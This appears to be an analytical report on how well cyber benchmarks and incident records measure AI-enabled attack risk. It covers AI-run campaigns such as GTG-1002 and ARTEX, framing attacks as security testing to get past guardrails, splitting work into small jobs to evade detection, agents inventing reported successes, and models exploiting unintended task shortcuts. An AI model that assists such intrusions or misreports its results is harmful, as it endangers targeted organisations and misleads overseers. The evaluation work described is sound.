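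Amazon has more direct evidence from its decoy systems, which recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, mostly searching for credentials to commercial AI models. The attackers used the stolen credentials to pay for more searching. But IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify the successes the agents reported on other people's systems. An agent's own account of its success is poor evidence, as Claude's invented findings in 2025 showed.

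### Who can see AI in an attack

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in the GTG-1002 case, but says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across leading models. The ARTEX evidence makes that doubtful. On the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed, Chinese models were the most common, especially the cheap Flash versions of DeepSeek, which showed no obvious guardrails when users described the work as security testing. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026) reports that the NCSC has also observed Russian attackers adapting and retraining open-source models. Attackers can run such models on their own computers, without an account that a provider could ban.

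The FBI's evidence is selective too, because it comes from attackers' systems that investigators found. The FBI expects that there are more ARTEX installations on private systems. Attackers who leave a control panel open to the internet are probably not among the most careful.

Skill also affects which attackers developers notice. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed it. An experienced attacker who occasionally asks a model an innocent-looking programming question may never attract attention, and so would not be among the 832 accounts. Developers' records therefore probably overrepresent clumsy users relative to experts.

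Victims can seldom tell that an attacker used AI. LameHug was an exception because its requests to the model were inside the program, where CERT-UA could read them. If the attackers had instead got the same commands from a chatbot beforehand and pasted them in, CERT-UA would have found ordinary malware. Help with developing malware leaves almost no trace for victims to find, yet it was the most common use of AI in Anthropic's data, where 560 of the 832 account holders used Claude for it.

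Detected cases then go through a second selection, for publication. GTG-1002 received its own report, while most of the other accounts appear only in percentages. Companies that sell AI or security also have a commercial interest in publicizing striking cases, as Anthropic's critics noted. But AI developers also have reasons not to publish, since every such report shows that their safeguards failed, at least for a while.

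Developers' records include failed attacks, which is one advantage they have over breach data. Because Anthropic counted targets as well as intrusions, its report gives a rough success rate for an AI-run campaign. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means three to six, the rate was between 10% and 20%. That rate applies to one well-resourced group and a model from 2025, but published cases of AI misuse rarely include the number of targets.

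### Is AI use modest, or undercounted?

One of the few overall figures comes from the security company Rapid7, which found that AI was an operational component in 8% of the threat reporting it tracked. This is a share of reports, not attacks, and the selection described above could make it too high or too low as an estimate for attacks.

If AI played a part in 32% of attacks but investigators recognised it in only a quarter of those, it would appear in 8% of reports. It would also appear in nearly 8% of reports if it played a part in only 4% of attacks, investigators always recognised it, and its novelty made those attacks twice as likely to be written up. Rapid7's figure is compatible with both scenarios, and nobody has measured the recognition rate or the publicity effect well enough to choose between them.

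There is strong reason to think that AI-assisted attacks, as distinct from AI-run ones, are undercounted. Writing and disguising code are the most common uses in Anthropic's records. Both leave little evidence with the victim, and an attacker can do both with a model that no American company monitors. Programmers everywhere now use AI to write code, and malware writers very likely do too. A low count of such attacks mostly reflects how hard they are to recognise.

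That does not necessarily mean much additional harm. An attacker who could already write the malware, or buy it, may have saved only a few hours. Lukošiūtė and Swanda made the same argument about phishing emails.

For AI-run attacks, the low counts up to the summer of 2026 are more believable, because such attacks are fast and noisy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ARTEX produces traffic likely to set off alerts, and Anthropic detected GTG-1002 while it was still under way. Investigators also have strong reasons to publicise an AI-run attack when they find one. They could have missed a quiet campaign on a privately run model, but probably not hundreds of them. AI-run attacks were therefore probably rare until around August 2026 and have probably become much more common since.

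It is still unclear how common AI-assisted attacks are. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the British cases since September as "several" incidents, which is small beside the 1,831 reports the NCSC received in the preceding year. The warnings may also raise the count, because defenders who have just read about ARTEX will look for it in their logs. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, but one expected attack is little evidence of how common AI-assisted attacks are in general.

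## Do the test tasks match what attackers do?

Sorting test tasks by ATT&CK tactic shows which parts of an attack a test leaves out. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, 2025) does this for six penetration testing benchmarks. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### Six benchmarks sorted by tactic

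The six benchmarks range from puzzles to simulated company networks. NYU CTF Bench consists mostly of capture-the-flag tasks on a single machine. 3CB tests one technique at a time, with about one machine per scenario. GoAD reproduces the Windows system that many companies use to manage accounts, and MHBench has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines each. For five of the benchmarks, the team relied on what the designers had written about the techniques involved. MHBench's designers had not listed the techniques, so the team inferred them from the designers' description of the networks.

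| Benchmark | Preparation and initial access | Four later tactics | Lateral movement alone | Wider count of later tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% | 51% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% | 67% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% | 50% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% | 80% |

The "four later tactics" are persistence (keeping access), privilege escalation, lateral movement and collection, all of which require a foothold. These tactics account for less than half of the tasks in every benchmark, and Missotten and colleagues conclude that tests neglect the later part of an attack.

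The conclusion depends heavily on which tactics count as "later". The last column re-adds the team's own percentages and also counts credential access, discovery, command and control, exfiltration and impact, which mostly happen after entry too. At least half the tasks in five of the six benchmarks then fall in the later stages, and GoAD's share rises from 10% to 90%. This wider count slightly overstates the later stages, since an attacker can also guess a password from outside, but it makes it hard to argue that the benchmarks generally neglect them.

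Gaps in single tactics are harder to dismiss. NYU CTF Bench and AI-Pentest-Benchmark contain no lateral movement. AI-Pentest-Benchmark, GoAD and AutoAttacker have no tasks on command and control or exfiltration, although Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone obtained data. Omitting exfiltration may not matter much, because copying files is often easy for an intruder who already has the right account. Omitting lateral movement is more serious. It took up several days of the Capita attack, and a test on one machine cannot include it. Even the 7% of 3CB that covers lateral movement tests only the technique, not the search for a route through an unfamiliar network.

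Missotten and colleagues say that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement, which would make MHBench's 11% far too low. The 80% comes from a 2016 white paper by the security company Smokescreen. The paper is no longer available at its original address, so readers can't easily check how the company arrived at the figure. Missotten and colleagues also cite the median time that intruders go undetected, which was 11 days in Mandiant's figures for 2024. But that measures how long defenders take to notice an intruder, who may spend much of that time waiting. It is plausible that the true share is higher than 11%, since the Capita attacker got in within minutes and then stayed for nine days, but test designers should not use 80% as a target.

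It is also unclear what share of tasks should involve lateral movement. An intrusion involves many tactics, so lateral movement could be part of nearly every serious attack and still be a small part of the work. The right share also depends on which attackers the benchmarks are meant to represent. Among the 832 Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, 6.5% used the model for lateral movement, and by that standard the benchmarks do not have especially few lateral movement tasks. However, some 69% of those accounts used Claude to develop malware or other capabilities, which ATT&CK classes as resource development, and none of the six benchmarks gives that tactic more than 5% of its tasks. Shares of accounts and shares of tasks are different units, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

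So sorting tasks by tactic can show which tactics the tests leave out, but it is a poor way to judge whether the tests give each tactic a realistic share of the tasks. Missotten and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect an easy task with a realistic label. They add that designers choose capture-the-flag tasks by unclear and inconsistent criteria, which could inflate the scores. This is close to an accusation of cherry-picking, but they don't show that anyone chose tasks to raise scores.

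Later lists of benchmarks lean towards software flaws. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues list eleven widely used benchmarks, including CyberGym, in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Five of them concern finding, triggering or repairing flaws. Zhuo's team writes that benchmarks do not cover exploit chaining (using several flaws in sequence) or command and control. This is slightly too strong for command and control, because their list includes NYU CTF Bench, and Missotten's team put 3% of that benchmark's tasks under that tactic.

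In late 2026, Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini 4 compared its models with rivals on four cyber benchmarks: CWE-Bench, SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and WebExploitBench. All four appear from their names to be about software weaknesses. Gemini 4 Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro and 51.3% on WebExploitBench. Such scores are relevant to real attacks because nearly a third of recorded breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, but they are weak evidence of how a model would do in attacks that begin another way.

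### When the label fits but the task does not

Even if a benchmark had the right share of every tactic, Lukošiūtė and Swanda would still object to reading its score as a measure of risk, because a capability causes harm only if attackers adopt it and benefit from it. They list four things that encourage adoption: lower costs, the ability to attack many targets at once, ease of use, and a better chance of getting past defences. The amount of harm then depends on who adopts the capability, whether it allows new kinds of attack, and whether it enables people who could not attack before.

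They also give an example of a task that has the right label but may measure the wrong thing. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of whether a model can write a flawless scam email measures a skill that these scammers don't want. The argument applies less to attackers who target one company, since they need a specific employee to believe them.

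Lukošiūtė and Swanda designed their own test to be realistic. Its 100 questions are small requests an attacker might make to a chatbot during an attack, such as help with a faulty script, and they don't mention a crime. A question can fall under more than one ATT&CK tactic. Defense evasion has 23 questions, persistence has 18, and discovery and collection have 17 each. Reconnaissance has only 3, and resource development, initial access and lateral movement have none. The percentages in their table, such as 15.6% for collection, are the number of questions divided by the number of techniques ATT&CK lists for each tactic, not shares of the test.

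Many of the gaps in cyber tests probably arise because evaluators test what they can grade. The result can be as lopsided as if they had picked the cases to suit the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose techniques for which they could write a detailed question and have a computer check the answer. That is hard to do for how an attacker gets in, which depends on the exact target. Missotten's team mentions a similar obstacle with phishing, which is hard to simulate reliably because it requires a person to be fooled.

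Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are long out of date. The models refused at most 10% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because a chatbot of this kind speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill. They added that an open-source tool that automated the work after a break-in would be much more worrying, since anyone could use it. ARTEX, which appeared in 2026, is close to such a tool, so their moderate rating does not apply to current attacks, though their reasoning still does.

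The main objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so a broad set of capability tests is useful as an early warning even if most of the tested skills never matter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that any list of risk factors will be incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and have to prioritize. Both positions are compatible with broad testing, as long as nobody reports the results as an estimate of harm.

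### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind tried to design a test that accounts for what holds attackers back. They proposed a basket of attacks to track how far AI lowers the cost of each, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a representative basket of goods.

The team first selects the basket from records of attacks and AI misuse. It then identifies the stages of each attack that take a lot of resources, which it calls bottlenecks, and writes tasks to test whether a model can get through them. Finally, it combines the results into one score, possibly giving more weight to attacks that are common or critical. Google DeepMind (2025) described the framework as the most comprehensive evaluation of its kind and said that it covered every phase of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues call the basket representative. The score can be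 representative too only if each step from the records to the tasks preserves the match with real attacks.

The records of the 12,000 attempts to misuse AI come from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which examined how known "advanced persistent threat" groups (skilled and usually state-backed attackers) had used Gemini. The groups came from more than 20 countries. Their requests included help with researching published flaws, drafting fraudulent business emails, fixing scripts and finding sensitive documents in large collections.

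These records leave out most of the attackers defenders face. Verizon links only about 15% of breaches to states, and Google's sample covered state groups that it already knew and that chose an American company's model. Many of the requests were for preparation, and a request does not show that an attack followed. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's users represent attackers in general. Building malware was the most common use in Anthropic's records, while the state groups in Google's did a good deal of background research.

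Besides data on Gemini's users, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on outside experts, security companies' reports, Mandiant's intelligence, and a database of significant incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. These sources added information about criminals and older attacks. But the researchers used the Gemini data to judge how likely each kind of attack was, so the habits of state-linked users still influenced which attacks they chose.

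The team counts seven types of attack but describes six: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system until it fails), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database) and zero-day attacks. The team may have counted phishing and "spear phishing", which is aimed at a chosen person, as two types.

A single attack can fall under several categories in this list, so the categories can't be turned into shares that add up to 100%. Phishing is a way in, malware is a tool, denial of service is a goal, and a zero-day is a flaw. For example, the team lists a ransomware attack on the lender loanDepot under phishing, but lists the ransomware group Black Basta under malware.

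The list for this step omits stolen credentials, which played a part in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied. This is the clearest mismatch with the incident records, although some of the test's tasks do involve credentials, as their names show. The list includes man-in-the-middle attacks, but neither Verizon nor Mandiant lists interception as a main way in. Of the team's three examples, one is a piece of adware and another is a weakness in Wi-Fi security.

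Rodriguez and colleagues favoured attack types that they expected AI to help with, so their selection also depends partly on a guess about how much AI helps attackers, which is what the test is supposed to measure. If the guess is good, a model's average effect will be larger on the selected attacks than on a random set. This bias did not produce an alarming score, because the model they tested did badly, but it would matter more with a stronger model.

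### Where the cost of an attack lies

To find the bottlenecks, the team listed candidates from Mandiant's detailed accounts of attacks, then checked the list with a survey. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google security expert of average skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, among them Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each expert took two cases and estimated the days of labour and the other expenses for every phase. Two experts covered each of seven cases, and one covered each of the other six. The experts could revise their estimates after a colleague commented on them.

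The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. The table shows the average costs next to the 32 tasks the team names. The other 18 of the 50 tasks are variants of these, and the team does not say how many belong to each phase.

| Phase of the attack | Average share of cost | Named tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19.2% | 5 |
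| Weaponization (preparing tools and exploits) | 35.9% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw) | 9.8% | 8 |
| Installation (securing a foothold) | 3.2% | 3 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 4 |
| Actions on objectives (theft or damage) | 17.6% | 4 |

Weaponization was a bottleneck in 9 of the 13 attacks and accounted for more than a third of the cost on average, but only 4 of the 32 named tasks fall under it. Exploitation accounted for less than a tenth of the cost and has 8 named tasks. These counts don't prove a mismatch, because the balance would be very different if all 18 variants were weaponization tasks. Some tasks could also be sorted differently. For example, "exploit public-facing application" counts as weaponization but could as easily count as exploitation. Still, there is no sign in the list that the team wrote tasks in proportion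 to cost.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose the survey's 13 attacks because each caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-scale espionage. The difficulty of each stage is different for attackers who want a routine ransom payment. They can buy malware, as the Capita attacker may have done with the commercial tool used on the first morning, or take over a foothold from another group, as happened in 10% of Mandiant's cases. Preparing tools may therefore be one of the easier stages for them.

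A single case can also change the averages a lot. Across the cases where the final phase was a bottleneck, its mean cost was $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it.

In the survey, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives together made up about 27% of the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lateral movement takes 80% of an attacker's time. Part of the difference arises because the seven-phase model has no separate phase for lateral movement. Part may come from the cases, because an attacker who builds a new weapon spends heavily before the attack begins. Together the two figures leave it uncertain which stages are hard for an ordinary intruder, and test designers need to know this to target those stages.

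### Fifty tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write the 50 tasks and avoided using tasks from public competitions, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. This also means that a reader who has only the names of the tasks can't judge how realistic they are.

The tasks cover some things that many benchmarks leave out. The evasion tasks require the model to complete an operation without setting off monitoring software, and the network simulations require it to work through several connected machines. The list also has tasks in every phase from reconnaissance to exfiltration, as Google claims. But none of the 32 task names refers to phishing or denial of service, which are both attack types in the basket.

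The team deliberately confined each exploitation task to a single service, machine, protocol or application, partly to stop the model from getting around the flaw, for example by stealing credentials. This makes the score a cleaner measure of one skill, but it also excludes a realistic solution. A real attacker who finds a password has no reason to exploit the flaw, and the incident records suggest that this happens often.

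The original trial tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now outdated model, which could run 30 commands per attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues give the number of tasks solved as 11 in one place and 12 in another. The count of 12 includes both trivial tasks, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The success rate across all attempts was 16%. It reached 40% on operational security (staying hidden) but was 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

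Those last two rates show how much a model's score depends on the weight given to each skill. If a score combined only these two skills and counted them equally, it would be about 23%. The same model would score about 33% with four-fifths of the weight on operational security, and 13% with four-fifths on exploitation.

The team also set out to measure cost, but the number of solved tasks doesn't measure it. A model could solve a task at greater expense than a human expert, or fail it but still save the expert most of the work. To account for this, experts in later assessments have estimated how much of each phase a model could automate. That may be the best available method, but it again relies on judgement for something the test was meant to measure.

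### Newer models and harder tasks

By November 2025, models had solved nearly all of the original tasks. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. On two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both after reading the transcripts and deciding that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

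The rise from 0 of 12 tasks solved to 11 of 12 reflects real progress, but the test conditions also changed. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and had a scaffold that prompted it to revise its plans. Google ran 10 to 200 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a fair way to look for a model's upper limit, since attackers can also try repeatedly, but 11 of 12 is the share of tasks solved at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

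Google had expected the tasks to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder ones. Each simulates a whole attack, for example scouting a network, exploiting a flaw, mapping what lies behind it and exploiting another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google says the new set extends coverage to all seven attack types, which confirms that the original 50 tasks did not cover them all.

Within one assessment, the same model solved 11 of the 12 hard single tasks and none of the 13 full attacks. The first result was enough to pass Google's "alert threshold", a warning level. Google relied on the second to conclude that the model was still below its "critical capability level", at which it would add significantly to the expected harm from high-impact attacks. A reader who saw only the older single tasks would have been much more alarmed, and checking the mix of tactics in those tasks would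 not have revealed the problem.

The zero is more than a year old, and newer models have surpassed it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro's, though still below the critical level, and gives no task counts. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* says the summary of the model's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". These thresholds cover several kinds of danger, so the remark is not a result on cyberattacks. He also complains that Google's full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) often gives scores without making clear what they mean. GPT-6.2 Astra has completed AISI's hardest range in every attempt, so there is little reason to think the strongest models still usually fail at long sequences.

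### Common stages or hard ones?

A defender of Google's approach can reply that most of these mismatches do not matter. The test is meant to give warning when AI makes serious attacks much cheaper, so it should concentrate on the expensive stages, however rare they are.

The reply rests on a simple calculation. If a stage makes up a share *c* of an attack's cost, and a model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*, the total cost falls by a fraction *c* × *r*. On the survey's averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would save 18% of the total, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. A test that weighted the two stages equally, or by how often they occur in incident reports, would miss this difference. To estimate the savings on a given attack, each stage has to be weighted by its share of the cost.

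The same reasoning supports the choice of 13 famous attacks. Google says its cyber risk modelling concerns high-impact attacks and draws on ten or more of the worst from the past 15 years. The modelling therefore has a stated target population, which most benchmarks lack, but that population excludes ordinary ransomware.

The reply justifies testing the hard stages, but the named tasks do not clearly do so, since there are half as many for weaponization as for exploitation. The reply also depends on attackers following the same route as before. If a model makes it easy to find and use passwords, an attacker who would once have built an exploit may not need one. The model would then save effort at a stage that the survey counted as easy, or through a method that the basket left out. The spread of ARTEX, whose users go after default passwords and badly configured systems, suggests that this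 is a practical concern.

Estimating expected harm also requires knowing how often each attack happens. An 18% saving on an attack that happens once a decade may matter less than a 5% saving on one that happens every day, depending on the damage each does. There are too few cases of the worst attacks to estimate their rate. The rate of ordinary intrusions is better known, but nobody has done an equivalent survey of costs for them.

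For Google's purpose, matching the hard stages is probably the better aim, and moving from 50 single tasks to 13 full attacks improved the test's realism more than any adjustment of the shares would have. But the estimates of what is hard will need regular updating, because the experts judged what each phase would cost a person working without AI. If models have since made exploits cheap to produce, weaponization no longer accounts for a third of the cost, and the 2025 survey no longer identifies the most expensive part of an attack.

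## How does choosing easy subtasks inflate measured risk?

A test with the wrong mix of tasks gives too high a score only if the model does better, on average, at the kinds of task the test overrepresents than at the kinds it underrepresents. The size of the error can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a wrong mix

As before, the success rate on real attacks is the sum of *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the share of real attacks of kind *k* and *s*ₖ is the model's success rate at that kind. A test whose tasks have the shares *v*ₖ reports the sum of *v*ₖ × *s*ₖ instead, and the difference is the bias:

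bias = Σ (*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ) × *s*ₖ

In the example below, the real shares come from Verizon's figures on how attackers first get in. The test shares and the success rates are invented.

| Kind of attack | Real share (*w*) | Test share (*v*) | Invented success rate (*s*) | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.8 | +0.392 |
| Abused credentials | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −0.012 |
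| Everything else | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.092 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.288 |

The success rate is 0.70 on the test but 0.41 on the mix of tasks in real attacks. This gap can arise without any falsified results, since the model does succeed at 80% of the exploitation tasks.

A test can overrepresent one kind of attack only by underrepresenting another. This wouldn't bias the score if the model did equally well on every kind. If the test overrepresents attacks the model is bad at, the score will be too low.

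The objection also matters less as a model improves on every kind of subtask. With success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the same lopsided test would give 0.94 against a true 0.89, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.29. The strongest models of late 2026 may be close to this on some kinds of task, but ability can still be uneven. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Claude Mythos Preview 15th of 17 configurations at finding a type of web flaw that lets users open other people's records. The comparison is rough, because Semgrep, a code-scanning company, scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product set up to look for many types of flaw.

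The formula assumes that the test tasks are as hard as real attacks of the same kind. If they are easier, the model succeeds at them at some higher rate *t*ₖ, and the full error has two parts:

error = Σ (*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ) × *s*ₖ + Σ *v*ₖ × (*t*ₖ − *s*ₖ)

Suppose the exploitation tasks came with a hint, and the model would succeed at only 40% of real ones instead of 80%. Its true overall rate would then be 0.29. Reweighting the test score by the real shares would lower it from 0.70 to 0.41, which is still 0.12 too high because reweighting can't correct for tasks that are too easy.

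### Why an average misleads about a chain

An intruder usually needs several steps to work in the same attack. Suppose an attack has six required steps, and a model succeeds at five of them 90% of the time and at the sixth 10% of the time (these rates are invented too). Its average success rate across the steps is 77%, but if the outcomes are independent, it completes the whole attack about 6% of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.1).

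Success at one step may well be correlated with success at another, but without a second try or a way around the hardest step, the model can't complete the chain more often than it completes that step. The true rate is therefore at most 10%. Leaving out the hard step would give an average of 90% and a chain success rate of 59%.

Retries weaken this argument. With ten independent tries at the hard step, the model would get past it 65% of the time and complete the chain 38% of the time. But this assumes that the tries are independent and that the attacker can fail repeatedly without a defender stepping in. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find a flaw in a real open-source program, write an input that triggers it and repair it. Agents often failed in the same way again, and when they retried a failed task without guidance, they overwhelmingly failed it a second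 time. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of what went wrong, its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

Alternative routes weaken the argument further. If the attacker in the example had another way past the hard step that worked half the time, the chance of completing the chain would rise from 6% to about 32%. Agents do find other routes when a test allows it. GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in 65.9% of Shi and colleagues' tasks, but stopped the crash the designers had in mind in only 22.2% of all tasks. In about two-thirds of its successes, it had apparently repaired a different flaw. A test that accepts only the designers' route would count those as failures.

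The 6% figure shows that averages can mislead, but it is not a forecast. Zhuo and colleagues argue that even low success rates are profitable when attempts are cheap, so 6% may be high enough for an attacker with thousands of targets.

### Hints

Researchers can measure the effect of a hint by giving a model the same task with and without it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a model now long out of date, this way on 15 published flaws in open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions.

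The descriptions helped GPT-4 exploit flaws as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five.

Fang's team could use only flaws it could reproduce, which ruled out closed-source software, so the sample excludes products like the SAP, Oracle and Microsoft software in which Mandiant saw the most exploitation in 2025. The sample has only 15 cases, so each one changes the result by almost seven percentage points.

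Whether the description counts as an unfair hint depends on which attacks the evaluation is meant to represent. Anyone attacking through a one-day vulnerability can read the same description, and Verizon's data suggest that attackers mostly reuse flaws that have been public for years. The 87% figure is more relevant for those attacks, provided the attacker has already found a target with the flaw, while the 7% figure applies to attacks through unknown flaws. Later accounts sometimes omit this distinction. In its passage on autonomous exploitation, for example, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% but mentions neither the 7% nor that GPT-4 had the descriptions.

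CyberGym makes the amount of help explicit. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects and defined four levels of information:

- At level 0, the agent gets only the source code from before the repair.
- At level 1, the usual setting, it also gets a short description of the flaw.
- At level 2, it also gets a record of where the program crashed.
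- At level 3, it also gets the repair itself and the repaired code.

At level 1, CyberGym gives the agent a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it, at level 0. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because an agent at level 0 may find a real flaw other than the one the designers chose, and CyberGym does not count it.

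Wang and colleagues also removed cases in which the developers' notes said too little about the flaw. This makes the tasks fair, since an agent needs something to work from, but it leaves only flaws with a reasonably good hint. All the flaws involve memory errors that automated testing had already found, mostly in programs written in C or C++. An agent succeeds by making the program crash, which is well short of taking control of it.

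The best single model scored 17.9% when CyberGym came out, or 22.0% with extended reasoning. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and several companies now claim more than 90%, mostly at level 1. Scores this high are good evidence that a model can turn a vague public report into a working demonstration of the flaw, which is useful to an attacker who hopes to strike before organisations install a patch. They are much weaker evidence that the model can find flaws nobody has reported.

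Shi and colleagues tested more recent models in two settings. In one, the agent received an input that crashed the program, along with the crash record, and only had to repair the flaw. In the other, it received neither and had to find and trigger a flaw first.

| Model | Crash supplied | Nothing supplied | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 46.2 |
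| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 23.2 |

The table shows how much easier a task becomes when someone else has done the searching. It doesn't directly measure attacks, because repairing software is defensive work. The Opus 4.5 results also come from an earlier set of 615 tasks, while the others come from a set of 920.

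The table also suggests that hints help partly by saving money. Each run had a $10 spending limit, and removing that limit halved the gap for Opus 4.6, so an attacker with enough money may be able to do without some hints. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5.4 than for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. The 2024 drop from 87% to 7% therefore shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

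### Tasks split into steps

Evaluators sometimes help a model by dividing a task into questions. For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions and wrote a series of questions for each. In one task, the agent has to identify the file with leaked login details, the file with a flawed login check, the faulty part of the code, the kind of input that gets past it and, finally, the flag. The agent can answer each question only once before moving on to the next.

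Cybench reports three scores. Unguided performance is whether the agent finds the flag without the subtask questions. Subtask-guided performance is whether it finds the flag after working through those questions, and subtask performance is the share of them it answers correctly. In an example run, GPT-4o got the second question wrong but found the flag, so its subtask-guided score was 1 and its subtask score was 4/5.

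The subtask questions reveal much of the plan for solving the task. An agent that reads "Which file contains the account credentials?" learns that a file contains them, which helps it even if it answers wrongly. Like any average over a chain of steps, the subtask score can also rise while the agent completes no task.

Guided scores are still relevant to some attacks. The group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 also split its attacks into small jobs and gave them to Claude one at a time. A guided score is some evidence of what a model could do for an attacker who already knows how to plan an intrusion, but much weaker evidence of what it could do for a novice, who would not know which questions to ask. Because the last question is the same as the original task, evaluators can compare the guided and unguided scores to see how much the plan helped.

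In the unguided 2024 tests, the models solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Those models are obsolete, but the design remains useful because it measures difficulty by human solving time and reports the three scores separately.

### The dispute over AISLE's test

In April 2026, a disagreement over the AI model Mythos Preview showed how much depends on who chooses the code. To demonstrate the model's ability, Anthropic described old flaws that Mythos had found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. Mythos had also written an attack that gave an outsider control of a server by exploiting a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD.

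Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that finds software flaws with AI, suspected that much cheaper models could do much of this. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes his test. He isolated the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told eight small or cheap models what the function was for, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

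The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, and another explained most of it, even though the prompt contained a strong hint. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester, the prompt told the models to consider what happens when a certain counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested this and published the results. The models found the flaw in every run on the original code, but they also wrongly called the repaired code vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. This seriously weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have achieved it too.

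*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, measured how much it helps models to be given only the relevant code. Five models looked for the same two flaws, eight times each, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained the flaw. A model shown only one function can easily name the right one, so a better measure is whether it also explained how the flaw worked. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did this in 2 of 24 runs with the whole file and in 16 of 24 with the function alone.

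No model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw when given the whole file. When given only the relevant function, models fully explained it in four of the 40 runs, but in one of those four the model ended by calling the code safe. Summarising Semgrep's results in their review, the penetration tester writes that the models mostly failed even when they had the right function. This is true of OpenBSD but not of FreeBSD.

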